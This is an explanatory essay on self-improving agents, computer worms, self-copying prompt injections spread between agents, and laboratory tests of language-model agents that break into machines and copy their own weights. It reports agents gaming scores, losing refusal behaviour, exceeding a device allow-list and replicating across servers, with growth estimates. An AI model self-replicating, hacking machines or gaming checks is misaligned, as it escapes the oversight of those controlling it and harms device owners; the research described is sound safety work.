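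Simpler corrections had mixed results. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. A safety instruction in the evolved workflow reduced the rate of successful harmful answers only from 83.1% to 77.5%.

Corrections worked much better when researchers had an exact test of safe behaviour. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, started with programs that correctly checked whether a user had permission for each action. A language model then rewrote them to run more efficiently. One rewrite stored a permission and checked it again only if the permission's version number changed. This was safe until the researchers added a rule that let someone withdraw permission without changing that number.

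Under the new rule, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimized became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to block allowed actions instead, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct, so optimization did not always produce a hidden safety flaw.

The researchers next ran 48 searches with archive code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenEvolve. In 22 of them, the archive contained a correct program, but the search kept selecting an unsafe one because the stored scores dated from before the new rule. Retesting the archived programs fixed all 22 on the original tests. On new combinations of events, three of the 48 programs selected after retesting were still unsafe, compared with 25 when the search used the old scores.

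Some searches keep the current program whenever every proposed replacement fails, so a program known to be faulty can keep running. In all 14 cases where the current program and both proposals failed, returning to the original program restored safety. Repairs also worked better when the model edited the original program instead of the faulty one. From the same 42 faulty programs, 14 lineages were still unsafe after six generations when the model edited the faulty code, compared with one when it edited the original.

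In longer runs, Zhang, Wang and colleagues either tested every new version fully or returned to an earlier version that still passed. Both methods ended with fully correct programs and still cut running costs by more than 43% on average, not counting testing. These programs improved without becoming less safe, but people had supplied a correct starting program and precise rules for what it could do. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* treats it as an open question whether a system can stay safe through repeated changes without any human input.

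### Gaming, lost restraint and spreading

Gaming a score, losing trained restraint and acquiring a tendency to spread are separate changes. The agent that deleted the markers gamed its score, but nobody showed that it had become more willing to help with harmful requests. There is no sign that the coding agent that lost restraint, refusing fewer requests, also cheated on its benchmark. The refund experiment comes closest to combining gaming with lost restraint, because the agent learned to put ratings ahead of the business's interests. SEABench counts some losses of restraint, such as skipping a required confirmation, together with other errors, such as inventing facts.

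No agent in the language-model experiments was seen to acquire a tendency to copy itself. This is weak evidence that it could not happen, because the experiments were not designed to look for it. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the agents from their main experiments, but those agents worked in isolated environments with strict time limits.

These systems also select agents in a way that gives copying no direct advantage, unlike Avida, where evading Ofria's test helped fast copiers spread. A Darwin Gödel Machine agent that started copying itself to other machines would be no more likely to be chosen as a parent unless the copies raised its benchmark score.

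## Computer worms and self-copying prompts: growth measured on networks

Unlike a Darwin Gödel Machine agent, a computer worm has no evaluator to score it and persists only by copying itself to other machines. The number of copies grows if the worm's reproduction number is above 1. Several worms have passed that threshold on real networks, and researchers measured two of them closely enough to compare their growth with the logistic equation.

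### The Xerox worm

Some early worms were useful programs that ran with the permission of the machines' users. John Shoch and Jon Hupp built theirs at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which had just over 100 Alto computers on one network. Many were idle at night, and the researchers wanted programs that could spread across them and release them in the morning.

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes worms made up of segments running on separate machines. Each segment carried a number that set how many machines the worm should occupy. The segments sent one another status reports, and when one stopped reporting, the others found an idle machine and copied the program to it. The worm was therefore supposed to stop copying once it reached its set size.

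One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and by morning dozens of machines had crashed. When someone restarted a machine, the worm soon loaded itself again and caused another crash. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had been corrupted on its way between machines and could load but not start properly, so the worm remained incomplete and kept looking for new machines. If so, a copying error had disabled the worm's limit on growth but not its search for machines.

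Some of the computers were behind locked doors, so nobody could switch them off by hand. But the researchers had built in an emergency stop, a message that made every segment of the worm quit. The message stopped the worm and left 100 crashed machines around the building.

A worm could also outgrow its limit when its code was undamaged. Suppose a worm has two segments and the network splits between them. Each segment loses contact with the other and starts a replacement, so there are four segments when the connection returns. Shoch and Hupp added more error checks and a separate program that monitored the network and could shrink or stop any worm that grew too large. After the test period, the worms ran without trouble until someone stopped them, and one ran for over a month.

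### The Morris worm's one-in-seven rule

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released his worm on November 2, 1988. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the ruling in which the Second Circuit upheld his conviction, he wanted the worm to spread widely without attracting attention. Several copies on one computer would slow it down and reveal the worm, so each copy first checked whether its target already had one, and copied itself there if it did not.

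Morris feared that other programmers would protect their computers by making them falsely answer yes, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer. He expected the extra copies to disappear when people shut their computers down, which they typically did every week or two.

This failed because Morris greatly underestimated how often the copies would check the same computers. A copy that receives 70 yes answers in its lifetime makes ten duplicates, and each duplicate starts checking computers too. The duplicates would die out only if the reproduction number were below one, meaning that the average copy received fewer than seven yes answers in a week or two. Morris's rule slowed duplication to a seventh of what it would have been with no check, but the number of copies could still grow exponentially after every vulnerable computer had one. Growth was then limited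 by how many copies the computers could run before they stalled or crashed.

When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but it had clogged the network and the message arrived too late to help. *Computer Security* (Hoy, Brewer and colleagues, 1989), a US General Accounting Office report, gives the reported number of computers affected as up to 6,000 of the more than 60,000 on the Internet. Most sites got rid of the worm within two days, largely through the work of university computer experts.

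### Code Red and its logistic curve

The Code Red worm infected web servers that ran Microsoft's IIS software. Each copy tried random Internet addresses and infected any vulnerable server it found. The first version, which appeared in mid-July 2001, spread slowly because all copies started their random number generators from the same value, so new copies mostly tried addresses that older ones had already tried.

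A second version of Code Red appeared on July 19 with a different starting value for each copy. CAIDA, an Internet research group in San Diego, says this seemingly minor change had a major impact. CAIDA's paper *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) reports 359,104 infected machines in about 13 hours. At the peak, the worm infected more than 2,000 machines a minute.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted the logistic equation to the number of attempts that reached one monitored site per hour. Here *r* is the number of new victims each infected machine finds per hour at the start. The share of vulnerable machines already infected, *a*, then follows the curve

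a = 1/(1 + e^(−r(t − T)))

where T is the time at which half the machines are infected. The best fit had r = 1.8 an hour and T at about 16:54 Universal Time (UTC). Scaled to the 359,104 machines that Moore and Shannon counted, the curve gives these numbers:

| Time (UTC) | Share infected | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 0.01% | 53 |
| 14:00 | 0.5% | 1,900 |
| 16:00 | 17% | 59,000 |
| 17:00 | 54% | 196,000 |
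| 18:00 | 88% | 316,000 |
| 20:00 | 99.6% | 358,000 |

Two checks suggest that the curve is roughly right. Extended backwards, it reaches a single machine at about 09:47, close to Moore and Shannon's estimate that the outbreak started at around 10:00. At its steepest, it gives about 2,700 new infections a minute, compatible with the measured peak of more than 2,000. A gap in the monitoring data began near that peak, so the comparison can't be exact.

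The curve also doesn't account for repairs, and people were patching, restarting and disconnecting their machines throughout the day. Moore and Shannon give this as one reason the later data depart from the model. The other is that the worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight. By then it had few machines left to infect. Staniford and colleagues note that the number of copies had stopped rising a few hours earlier, though Moore and Shannon believe the worm would have infected some more machines if it had kept spreading.

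Code Red's code allowed it to spread again from August 1, and computers with wrong clocks had kept it running until then. This time r was only about 0.7. A worm that tries addresses at random finds vulnerable machines in proportion to how many exist, so the drop implies that owners had fixed more than half of them in 11 days, leaving about 39%. The worm still grew exponentially, doubling about every hour instead of every 23 minutes, and it kept coming back each month.

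Removing copies faster could have stopped the spread. When each infected machine was infecting 1.8 others an hour, owners would have had to clean the average machine within 33 minutes of infection, and protect it from reinfection, to bring the reproduction number below 1. In August they would have had 86 minutes.

### Slammer

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on January 25, 2003. It infected machines that ran Microsoft's SQL Server database software, for which a patch had existed for about six months. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second) in the first minute. Their monitors recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. The researchers consider this a minimum, because a fault in the worm's random number generator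 caused the monitors to miss some copies.

If one infected machine had kept doubling at that pace, the number of doublings needed to reach 75,000 would be

log₂ 75,000 ≈ 16.2

and 16.2 × 8.5 seconds is 138 seconds, or about 2.3 minutes. In reality, the worm's total scanning rate (the number of addresses that all copies together tried per second) reached its maximum after about three minutes, and the worm needed up to ten minutes to infect more than 90% of the vulnerable machines.

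A shortage of new victims explains little of this delay, because a logistic curve with the same initial doubling time and a limit of 75,000 machines passes 90% of that limit after 2.7 minutes. Undercounting doesn't explain it either, since even four times as many machines would take only two more doublings, or 17 seconds.

Slammer's scanning rate levelled off mainly because bandwidth was limited. Early on, the average infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second. At that speed, 75,000 machines would have tried 300 million a second, but the measured peak for the whole Internet was about 55 million, which roughly 14,000 machines could have produced at full speed. Beyond that point, new copies shared connections with existing ones and added little to the search. Some networks also failed altogether under the load. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) shows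 that the measured rate fits the logistic model extremely well until it abruptly levels out.

The gap may be even wider than these figures suggest. Moore and colleagues estimated that each infected machine at first found about seven victims a minute, or one every 8.6 seconds, and they treat this interval as equivalent to the doubling time of 8.5 seconds. But some copies find a victim sooner than average, and new copies start searching at once, so under the logistic equation the population doubles in ln 2 × 8.6, or about 5.9 seconds. At that rate it would reach 75,000 in 1.6 minutes. Treating the two times as equivalent may also explain why they give Code Red a doubling time of about 37 minutes, when the rate that Staniford and colleagues fitted implies 23.

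Slammer spread much faster than Code Red because it did not need replies from its targets. Code Red had to wait for a reply from every address it tried, and most addresses never replied. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet, so only the speed of the connection limited how fast it could send copies. Even so, Slammer probably infected fewer machines.

Many network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was unusually easy because the worm used a channel that carried little other critical traffic. Blocking relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. At the start, defenders would have had to remove each copy in less than nine seconds on average to bring the reproduction number below 1. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could work against a worm this fast.

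### Shai-Hulud and its successors

The most prominent recent worms spread through software packages, the ready-made components that programmers build into their programs. Many JavaScript packages come from a public registry called npm. In September 2025, a worm named Shai-Hulud began stealing developers' npm publishing credentials and using them to publish infected versions of those developers' packages. Anyone who installed one could become the next source. On September 23, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), a US government alert, reported over 500 compromised packages.

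Shai-Hulud didn't search random addresses, so the logistic model fits it less well. Its growth depended on how many publishers installed an infected package and how many other packages each of them could publish. The worm could infect 50 packages at once through one developer with access to them, but most installations led to no further copies because the user published nothing. The reported counts are totals, not measurements over time, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

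Defenders had an advantage they lacked against Slammer, because a single operator ran the registry that held the copies. Particle.news' *CERT Warns as Shai-Hulud npm Supply-Chain Attack Tops 500 Packages* reports that GitHub, which owns npm, and the registry's security team removed or blocked more than 500 malicious releases. This stopped people from installing those releases but did not revoke the credentials the worm had already stolen.

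Companies could also reinfect themselves while cleaning up. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes cases, handled by the security firm Sygnia, in which a victim had published infected packages and also used them internally. Restoring a system from those packages could restart the infection. Deleting a package removes one copy but may not lower the reproduction number, because whatever can produce more copies remains.

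The outbreaks recurred in 2026. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) lists several waves, of which ChainDrop was the largest with a published count. It began on August 4, when attackers took over the account of a developer who maintained a very popular package. By the next day it had compromised more than 430 packages, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). The two billion monthly installs in the title measure how widely people use those packages, and only a small part of them could have happened while the infected versions were available.

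Other early counts differ. *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a Russian news report, gives 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives about three times as many packages. The worm released an average of about five infected versions of each package, so counting releases as packages may partly explain the difference. All three reports date from about the first day of the outbreak, which is too early to show what ended it. Muncaster passes on advice to remove the infected versions, rebuild affected systems and replace every exposed credential.

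Later outbreaks looked much smaller at first. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September the security company Aikido found an old Shai-Hulud payload in four new releases, 111 days after its previous appearance. In October a variant got into one version of the tensorlake package, which the registry then withdrew. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) adds that this variant deletes the user's files if someone cancels the stolen credentials before cleaning the machine. Defenders must therefore clean the machine first, the reverse of the usual order, which gives the worm more time to use the credentials.

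### Prompts that copy themselves

A worm can also consist of text. A language-model agent reads its instructions and its data in the same form, so it may mistake an instruction in a message for a legitimate one. If that instruction makes the agent copy the message into what it sends other agents, the message reproduces. The text can be very short because the receiving agent supplies the model, the memory and the means of communication.

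The largest of the early simulations was Agent Smith, which Xiangming Gu and colleagues published in 2024. It had up to one million agents, all running LLaVA-1.5, a small open-weight model that accepts images. In each round the agents talked in random pairs, one asking a question and the other answering. The researchers put an altered image into the memory of a single agent. The alteration made agents choose the image from memory and send it on. It reached nearly all the million agents in 27 to 31 rounds.

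Gu and colleagues also worked out when such an infection dies out. Let c be the share of infected agents, β the chance that an infected agent who asks a question infects a healthy partner, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. An infected agent asks the question only half the time, so

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

When almost no agents are infected, each infected agent creates β/2 new infections per round and stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average, so the reproduction number is β/(2γ). If β is at most 2γ, the infection disappears. Otherwise, the infected share of agents settles at 1 − 2γ/β.

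| Chance of infection, β | Chance of recovery, γ | Reproduction number | Final share infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | unlimited | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 4 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

Unlike in the Code Red model, agents here can recover and become infected again, so the infection can level off while many agents are still healthy. The table also shows that a defence doesn't have to be perfect to work. Halving an agent's chance of infection has the same effect on the final share of infected agents as doubling its chance of recovery, and either can bring the reproduction number below 1.

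The simulation made spreading easy in two ways. First, every agent ran the same model, so an image that worked on one worked on all. In a population with several models, an image that affected only some of them would have a lower average β. Second, every agent talked to a random partner in each round, so the infection could not get trapped in a small group.

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi tested a more realistic setting in 2024 with Morris II, which they named after the 1988 worm. Their agents were email assistants that store incoming messages and look up relevant ones when drafting a reply. An infected message spreads only if the assistant retrieves it and the model reproduces it in an email to someone else. Suppose an assistant sends 40 emails before someone deletes the infected message, retrieves it for a tenth of them and copies it in half of those cases. If every copy reaches a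 new assistant, the reproduction number is 40 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2. A filter that catches more than half of the copies would end the outbreak.

Cohen and colleagues' filter caught every copy in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. Catching every copy is far more than the example requires, although an attacker who knew about the filter could try to write a message that evades it. Cohen and colleagues measured how well their message survived successive transfers between assistants, but they did not release it among real users, so the study gives no growth rate for a real email network.

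In *Prompt Infection*, also from 2024, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari studied much smaller groups of agents that passed text to one another. The infection again followed an S-shaped curve. Marking messages as coming from another agent greatly reduced the spread when combined with other safeguards. A more capable model was not necessarily safer, because once infected it carried out the malicious instructions more effectively.

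In 2025, security researchers moved from simulations to commercial products. Johann Rehberger demonstrated AgentHopper, a prompt that could pass from one coding agent to another through shared code, and the vendors fixed the flaws it relied on. The security company HiddenLayer demonstrated a similar prompt that coding assistants copied into new files. These demonstrations showed that real products could pass on a self-copying prompt, but they did not measure how many further agents each infected agent would reach, which determines whether an outbreak grows.

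The npm worms of 2026 spread as ordinary program code, not as self-copying prompts. The tensorlake variant looked for the settings of Anthropic's Claude among the credentials it stole, but it did not need a language model to accept an instruction. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how easily current models would pass on a self-copying prompt.

### Copying without evolving

Almost none of these worms and prompts evolved. Every copy of Slammer carried the same 376 bytes, including mistakes in the random number generator that kept individual copies from reaching large parts of the Internet. In the Agent Smith simulation, agents forwarded the same stored image each time. The Xerox worm may have changed at random, but the damaged program crashed every machine it reached, so it left no working descendants.

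People made the improvements that did occur. A programmer's correction between two releases turned Code Red from a slow worm into a fast one. Sygnia describes Shai-Hulud as changing continually since September 2025, and those changes also arrived with new waves. One could call this evolution with people as the mutation operator, since attackers keep what works and alter the rest, but its pace depends on them. A worm that infects 75,000 machines in ten minutes finishes spreading before anyone can write the next version.

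Worms have also competed without evolving, so that selection acted only between fixed designs. In August 2001, Code Red II, an unrelated program that used the same flaw, suppressed the original Code Red for a while. Staniford and colleagues saw 20,000 machines that had carried two different worms.

Unlike Slammer, self-copying prompts can change as they spread, because a language model may reword the text it passes on. Most rewording would probably damage the prompt. If each transfer preserves the working part nine times out of ten, only about 35% of chains still work after ten transfers (0.9^10). The prompt can still spread if every working copy reaches at least two new agents, because each then produces an average of at least 1.8 working copies (2 × 0.9). Among the surviving versions, those that models copy more reliably would become more common, which would be evolution in the full sense.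 The 2024 simulations measured how far a prompt written by researchers could spread, and did not report prompts that became better at spreading.

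## Language-model agents tested on copying themselves

The self-copying prompts of 2024 could be short because every assistant they reached already had a language model. An agent that spreads to machines without one must transfer gigabytes of its model's weights and get them to run on unfamiliar hardware. Since 2024, researchers in China, Britain and the United States have tested how much of this job agents can do.

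### What counts as a copy

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, count an agent as self-replicating if, without human help, it creates a separate, running copy of itself with the same abilities. The copy must answer requests and keep working if the original stops, so moving the files is not enough.

An agent falls short of this standard if it copies only its scaffold and the new scaffold uses the same model through the company that runs it. Such copies can multiply, but the company can stop them all by switching off the model. Pan and colleagues therefore tested open-weight models, which an agent can copy in full.

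The number of agents can grow exponentially only if the copies can also copy themselves. If an agent makes ten copies that cannot reproduce, the population stops growing once the original stops making copies.

### The Fudan studies

OpenAI and Google had already tested their own models, o1 and Gemini Pro 1.0, on separate skills that replication might require, and rated them at the lowest level of risk for self-replication. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai instead tested the whole process, and reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that agents built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, could copy themselves. In *Why Your Local AI Just Learned to Self-Replicate*, Freiberger gives their success rates as 50% to 90%.

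Pan and colleagues, also at Fudan, extended the test to 32 models with ten trials each. They supplied a general-purpose scaffold that let the model run commands, and a target machine that the agent could access, with only basic software installed. They told the agent to replicate itself but not how to do it. The agent had to transfer its files, install whatever was missing, and start the model and the scaffold.

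*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 of 32 models succeeded in copying themselves. The smallest to succeed had 14 billion parameters. The success rate rose from 10% for a model of that size to 70% for one with 123 billion. Size was not the only factor, because a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters also reached 70%. Each model had only ten trials, and one with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten about 35% of the time, so some of the other 21 may also be able to copy themselves.

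These results seem to contradict the companies' ratings, since the best models Pan and colleagues tested ranked well below o1 on public leaderboards. Part of the explanation is that their test, though complete, was fairly easy. Pan and colleagues also point out that the companies published too little about their scaffolds for others to repeat the companies' tests.

In further trials, the target machine lacked some software, had a restricted network connection or had too little storage. Some agents changed their plans and still copied themselves. Slammer's copies were all identical and could not adapt this way.

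### RepliBench

The Fudan agents started with access to a target machine. An agent operating alone would also have to obtain machines, and if its weights were secret, it would first have to get them out of the company that held them. In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested these abilities separately for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Their 86 tasks, in 20 families, cover four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, installing copies on new machines, and keeping them running for long periods.

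The best of the five models they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a "pass@10" score above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when only the hardest variants counted. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

A 50% score for succeeding at least once in ten attempts requires only about a 6.7% chance of success on each attempt. If replication took four independent steps of this difficulty, an agent with one attempt at each would complete all four about once in 50,000 tries. With ten attempts at each step, it would succeed about 6% of the time. A real agent's chances depend heavily on whether it can notice a failure and try again.

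Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat. They could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that companies require of new customers and to keep copies running reliably. Air and colleagues report that the success rate in AISI's evaluations rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI warns that an agent that passed every component task might still be unable to replicate from start to finish.

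### Palisade's test of the whole chain

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran a test in which an agent had to both break into a machine and copy a model onto it. They built target machines with one easily exploited weakness and no other defences. They gave the agent the target's name and told it to take control of the machine and install a working model there.

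The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. They could hand the second half of the job to a helper agent so that the first agent would not fill its context window. Claude and GPT agents have no access to their own weights, so they installed a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead. These runs were not self-replication by Pan and colleagues' definition, because the agent and the copy were different models.

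The table shows how far the agents got, leaving out runs in which they refused the task.

| Agent's model | Runs | Took control of the target | Obtained the weights there | Started the model | Copy answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 96% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
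| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 91% | 26% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 94% | 81% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% | 33% |

The success rate rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4 to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 in nine months. The rise is too large to be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 2% to 18% and about 65% to 90%. Counting refusals as failures lowers the rate for Opus 4.6 to 72.5% (29 of 40 runs). It lowers the rate for GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time, from 33% to 15%.

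Later Claude models improved almost entirely at the steps after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 took control of the target in every run but left a working copy in only two. Claude Opus 4.5 usually moved the weights and started the model, but in most of those runs the model never answered a request. The later models were better at a long installation job, which is the kind of work ordinary users also want agents to do. The targets were too easy to measure whether the later models had also become better at breaking in, because even the oldest Claude model succeeded every time.

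Claude's 81% success rate would also not carry over to the next generation, because the copy it leaves behind is a Qwen model that succeeded in only 19% of its runs. Qwen3.6-27B is a better guide to how a real lineage would do, since each copy had the same weights as its parent.

### Copies that make further copies

Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could repeat the process. They saved the machine that a successful Qwen3.5-122B-A10B agent had set up, started an agent on it, and gave that agent a new target with a different weakness. They then did the same with one of its successful copies.

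| Generation of copies | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Runs per working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 124 | 77 | 9 | 14 |
| Second | 114 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Third | 421 | 327 | 6 | 70 |

The researchers suspected that a name in the prompt had caused many of the refusals in the third generation. Without the refusals, the success rates were 19%, 9% and 6%. The copies had identical weights but different targets, so this decline does not show that they were deteriorating.

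The last column gives a rough condition for growth. At the third generation's success rate, a population would grow only if each copy made more than 70 attempts, on average, before someone removed it. Air and colleagues report that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of ten days before companies detect an intrusion. A copy that tried once an hour for ten days would make 240 attempts and produce more than three working copies. Its reproduction number would therefore be above 1 even at this low success rate, as long as it kept finding suitable machines.

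The researchers gave each agent its target, so the experiments did not test whether an agent could find a suitable server itself. The smaller Qwen models needed a server with one powerful data-centre chip, and the largest needed two. Few servers on the Internet have such chips, and Air and colleagues think that finding one an agent could also break into is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

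In most of these runs, the researchers' software started the agent on each new machine. In a harder version, the agent had to start its successor itself. In that version, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did so in 1 of 16.

Air and colleagues then ran one chain across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first machine and did not intervene again. Each agent took over the next machine, installed its own model and scaffold there and started its successor with the same prompt. The chain reached the fourth machine in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. They stopped it while the last copy was still working.

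This met the full definition of self-replication, and the copies reproduced. But it was a single successful demonstration, so it doesn't measure how often such a chain succeeds. Each agent also had only one target, so the copies formed a line rather than a branching tree. If every copy had kept making another every 54 minutes, there would have been eight copies after three rounds instead of four.

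### Anthropic's experiments with cheap devices

The shortage of suitable servers would matter less if agents could run on household electronics. Zhou and Freeman (2026) investigated this for Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They built on a June 2026 paper in which AI agents spread across a cluster of machines with graphics processors, taking model weights with them.

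Zhou and Freeman first tested whether a capable model could run on such devices. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 among them, because each box had only 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole model. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. The researchers divided and installed the model themselves, so this experiment did not test whether it could copy itself.

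In a second experiment, an agent using Qwen3.5-9B had to install another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and get it working on nine types of computer. It succeeded on eight, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. Ordinary malware usually carries instructions for the systems its programmer expected, but this agent could read error messages and work out what an unfamiliar machine needed.

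The third experiment came closest to a worm. Zhou and Freeman set up an isolated network of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices, and placed the worm on one of them. It had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. With GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth, completing 34 of 35 possible new installations. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that smaller open-weight models managed individual steps but could not complete the whole sequence.

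These trials show that the process was reliable, but they show little about how fast a population would grow. A network of eight machines is full after seven copies. Even when the worm reached every machine, its eight instances had made an average of 7/8 of a copy each, so the experiment could not have measured a reproduction number above 1.

GLM-5.2 also did not copy itself. 量子位 reports that it too installed Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment therefore tested whether a strong model could spread a weaker one. Llama 3.1 8B probably could not have continued the chain alone, because it was among the 32 models Pan and colleagues tested, and none with fewer than 14 billion parameters succeeded. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes the researchers who tested GLM-5.2 as concluding, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

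### Inheritance through notes

Zhou and Freeman also tested whether later agents could benefit from what earlier ones had learned. When an agent using Qwen3.5-9B failed or got stuck during installation, the system started a new one and gave it the previous agent's notes, error messages and record of what it had tried. In the first of six generations, 45% of attempts succeeded. In later generations, the success rate was between 61% and 84%.

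The model's weights never changed, so the improvement came from inherited text. Extra attempts alone would not explain it, because these are the success rates of separate generations, and each should have stayed near 45% without any learning.

This is one of the few measurements of inheritance in tests of agents that copy models. An agent writes down what it learned during its run and passes that on to the next agent, whereas Avida's programs inherited random changes. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired characteristics Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. It can allow much faster adaptation than random mutation because the next agent may learn exactly what to avoid from one failed attempt.

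Notes could determine whether a population grows. Raising the installation success rate from 45% to 84% multiplies the reproduction number by about 1.9 if nothing else changes. A population that would have died out with a reproduction number of 0.6 would instead have a reproduction number of 1.12 and grow.

The experiment does not show that such improvement would continue. The rate is already 84% and cannot exceed 100%. Notes about one device may also be useless on another, and agents can inherit bad conclusions as easily as good ones. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, saved memories made a coding agent much less likely to refuse harmful requests. In a spreading population, agents with misleading notes would leave fewer copies, so selection would act against those notes. Zhou and Freeman's system passed notes on but did not make lineages compete.

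量子位 reports that giving the small model a stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.8, did not help, because the small model could not generate the right questions when it got stuck. It doesn't need the right questions to use notes from a failed attempt.

### A doubling time of days

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on such devices to have a doubling time of days, compared with 8.5 seconds for Slammer. Nobody has watched such a population grow, but the estimate is plausible given the speed of the TV boxes. If an agent needed 100,000 tokens to set up one copy, a group of boxes producing 0.39 tokens a second would take about three days.

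Smaller models are faster but less reliable. Saxton ran the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on a single cheap computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. It produced about 13 tokens a second, about 33 times as fast as the 15 TV boxes. Saxton then gave it a list of three household devices and told it to refuse requests for any others. It still issued a command to switch on a garage light that was not on the list. An agent that makes such mistakes is unlikely to finish a long installation.

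Splitting a model also makes each copy harder to make, because one new copy of the 26-billion-parameter model needs 15 more boxes. If every box succeeded as often as the installations in the notes experiment, an agent would have to try 33 boxes per copy at a 45% success rate, or 18 at 84%. The actual number could be higher, since the boxes must also work together.

Even so, a slowly growing population could become large. At its peak, the Kimwolf botnet, a network of hijacked devices, had more than 2 million machines, many of them TV boxes. With 15 machines running each copy of the model, the botnet could run about 133,000 copies. Starting from one copy, a population that doubled every three days would reach that number after about 17 doublings, or just over seven weeks.

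All those copies together would have little computing power. At the speed Zhou and Freeman measured, they would produce about 52,000 tokens a second. 量子位 gives a higher figure from the study, 80,000, and equates it with the output of 40 H100 chips, which would fit in a single data centre. The greater concern is that the copies would persist, because there would be no central machine to switch off and many owners would never notice that their TV box was infected.

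The slow pace would still help defenders. If the population doubles every three days without any removals, removing each copy after 4.3 days on average would bring the reproduction number down to 1. Defenders against Slammer would have had only seconds. 量子位 mentions two measures from the study: internet providers could look for household devices that suddenly move gigabytes of data, and governments could ban weak default passwords, as Britain has done. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make systems harder to infect and to prepare for a world where such replicators "are here to stay".

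### The forecast for small models

Zhou and Freeman forecast that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2's performance on their tests by the end of 2026 if such models kept improving at their past rate. They said small replicators that carry their own weights might be possible soon afterwards. By early December, no published result had shown a model of that size completing Anthropic's eight-machine test.

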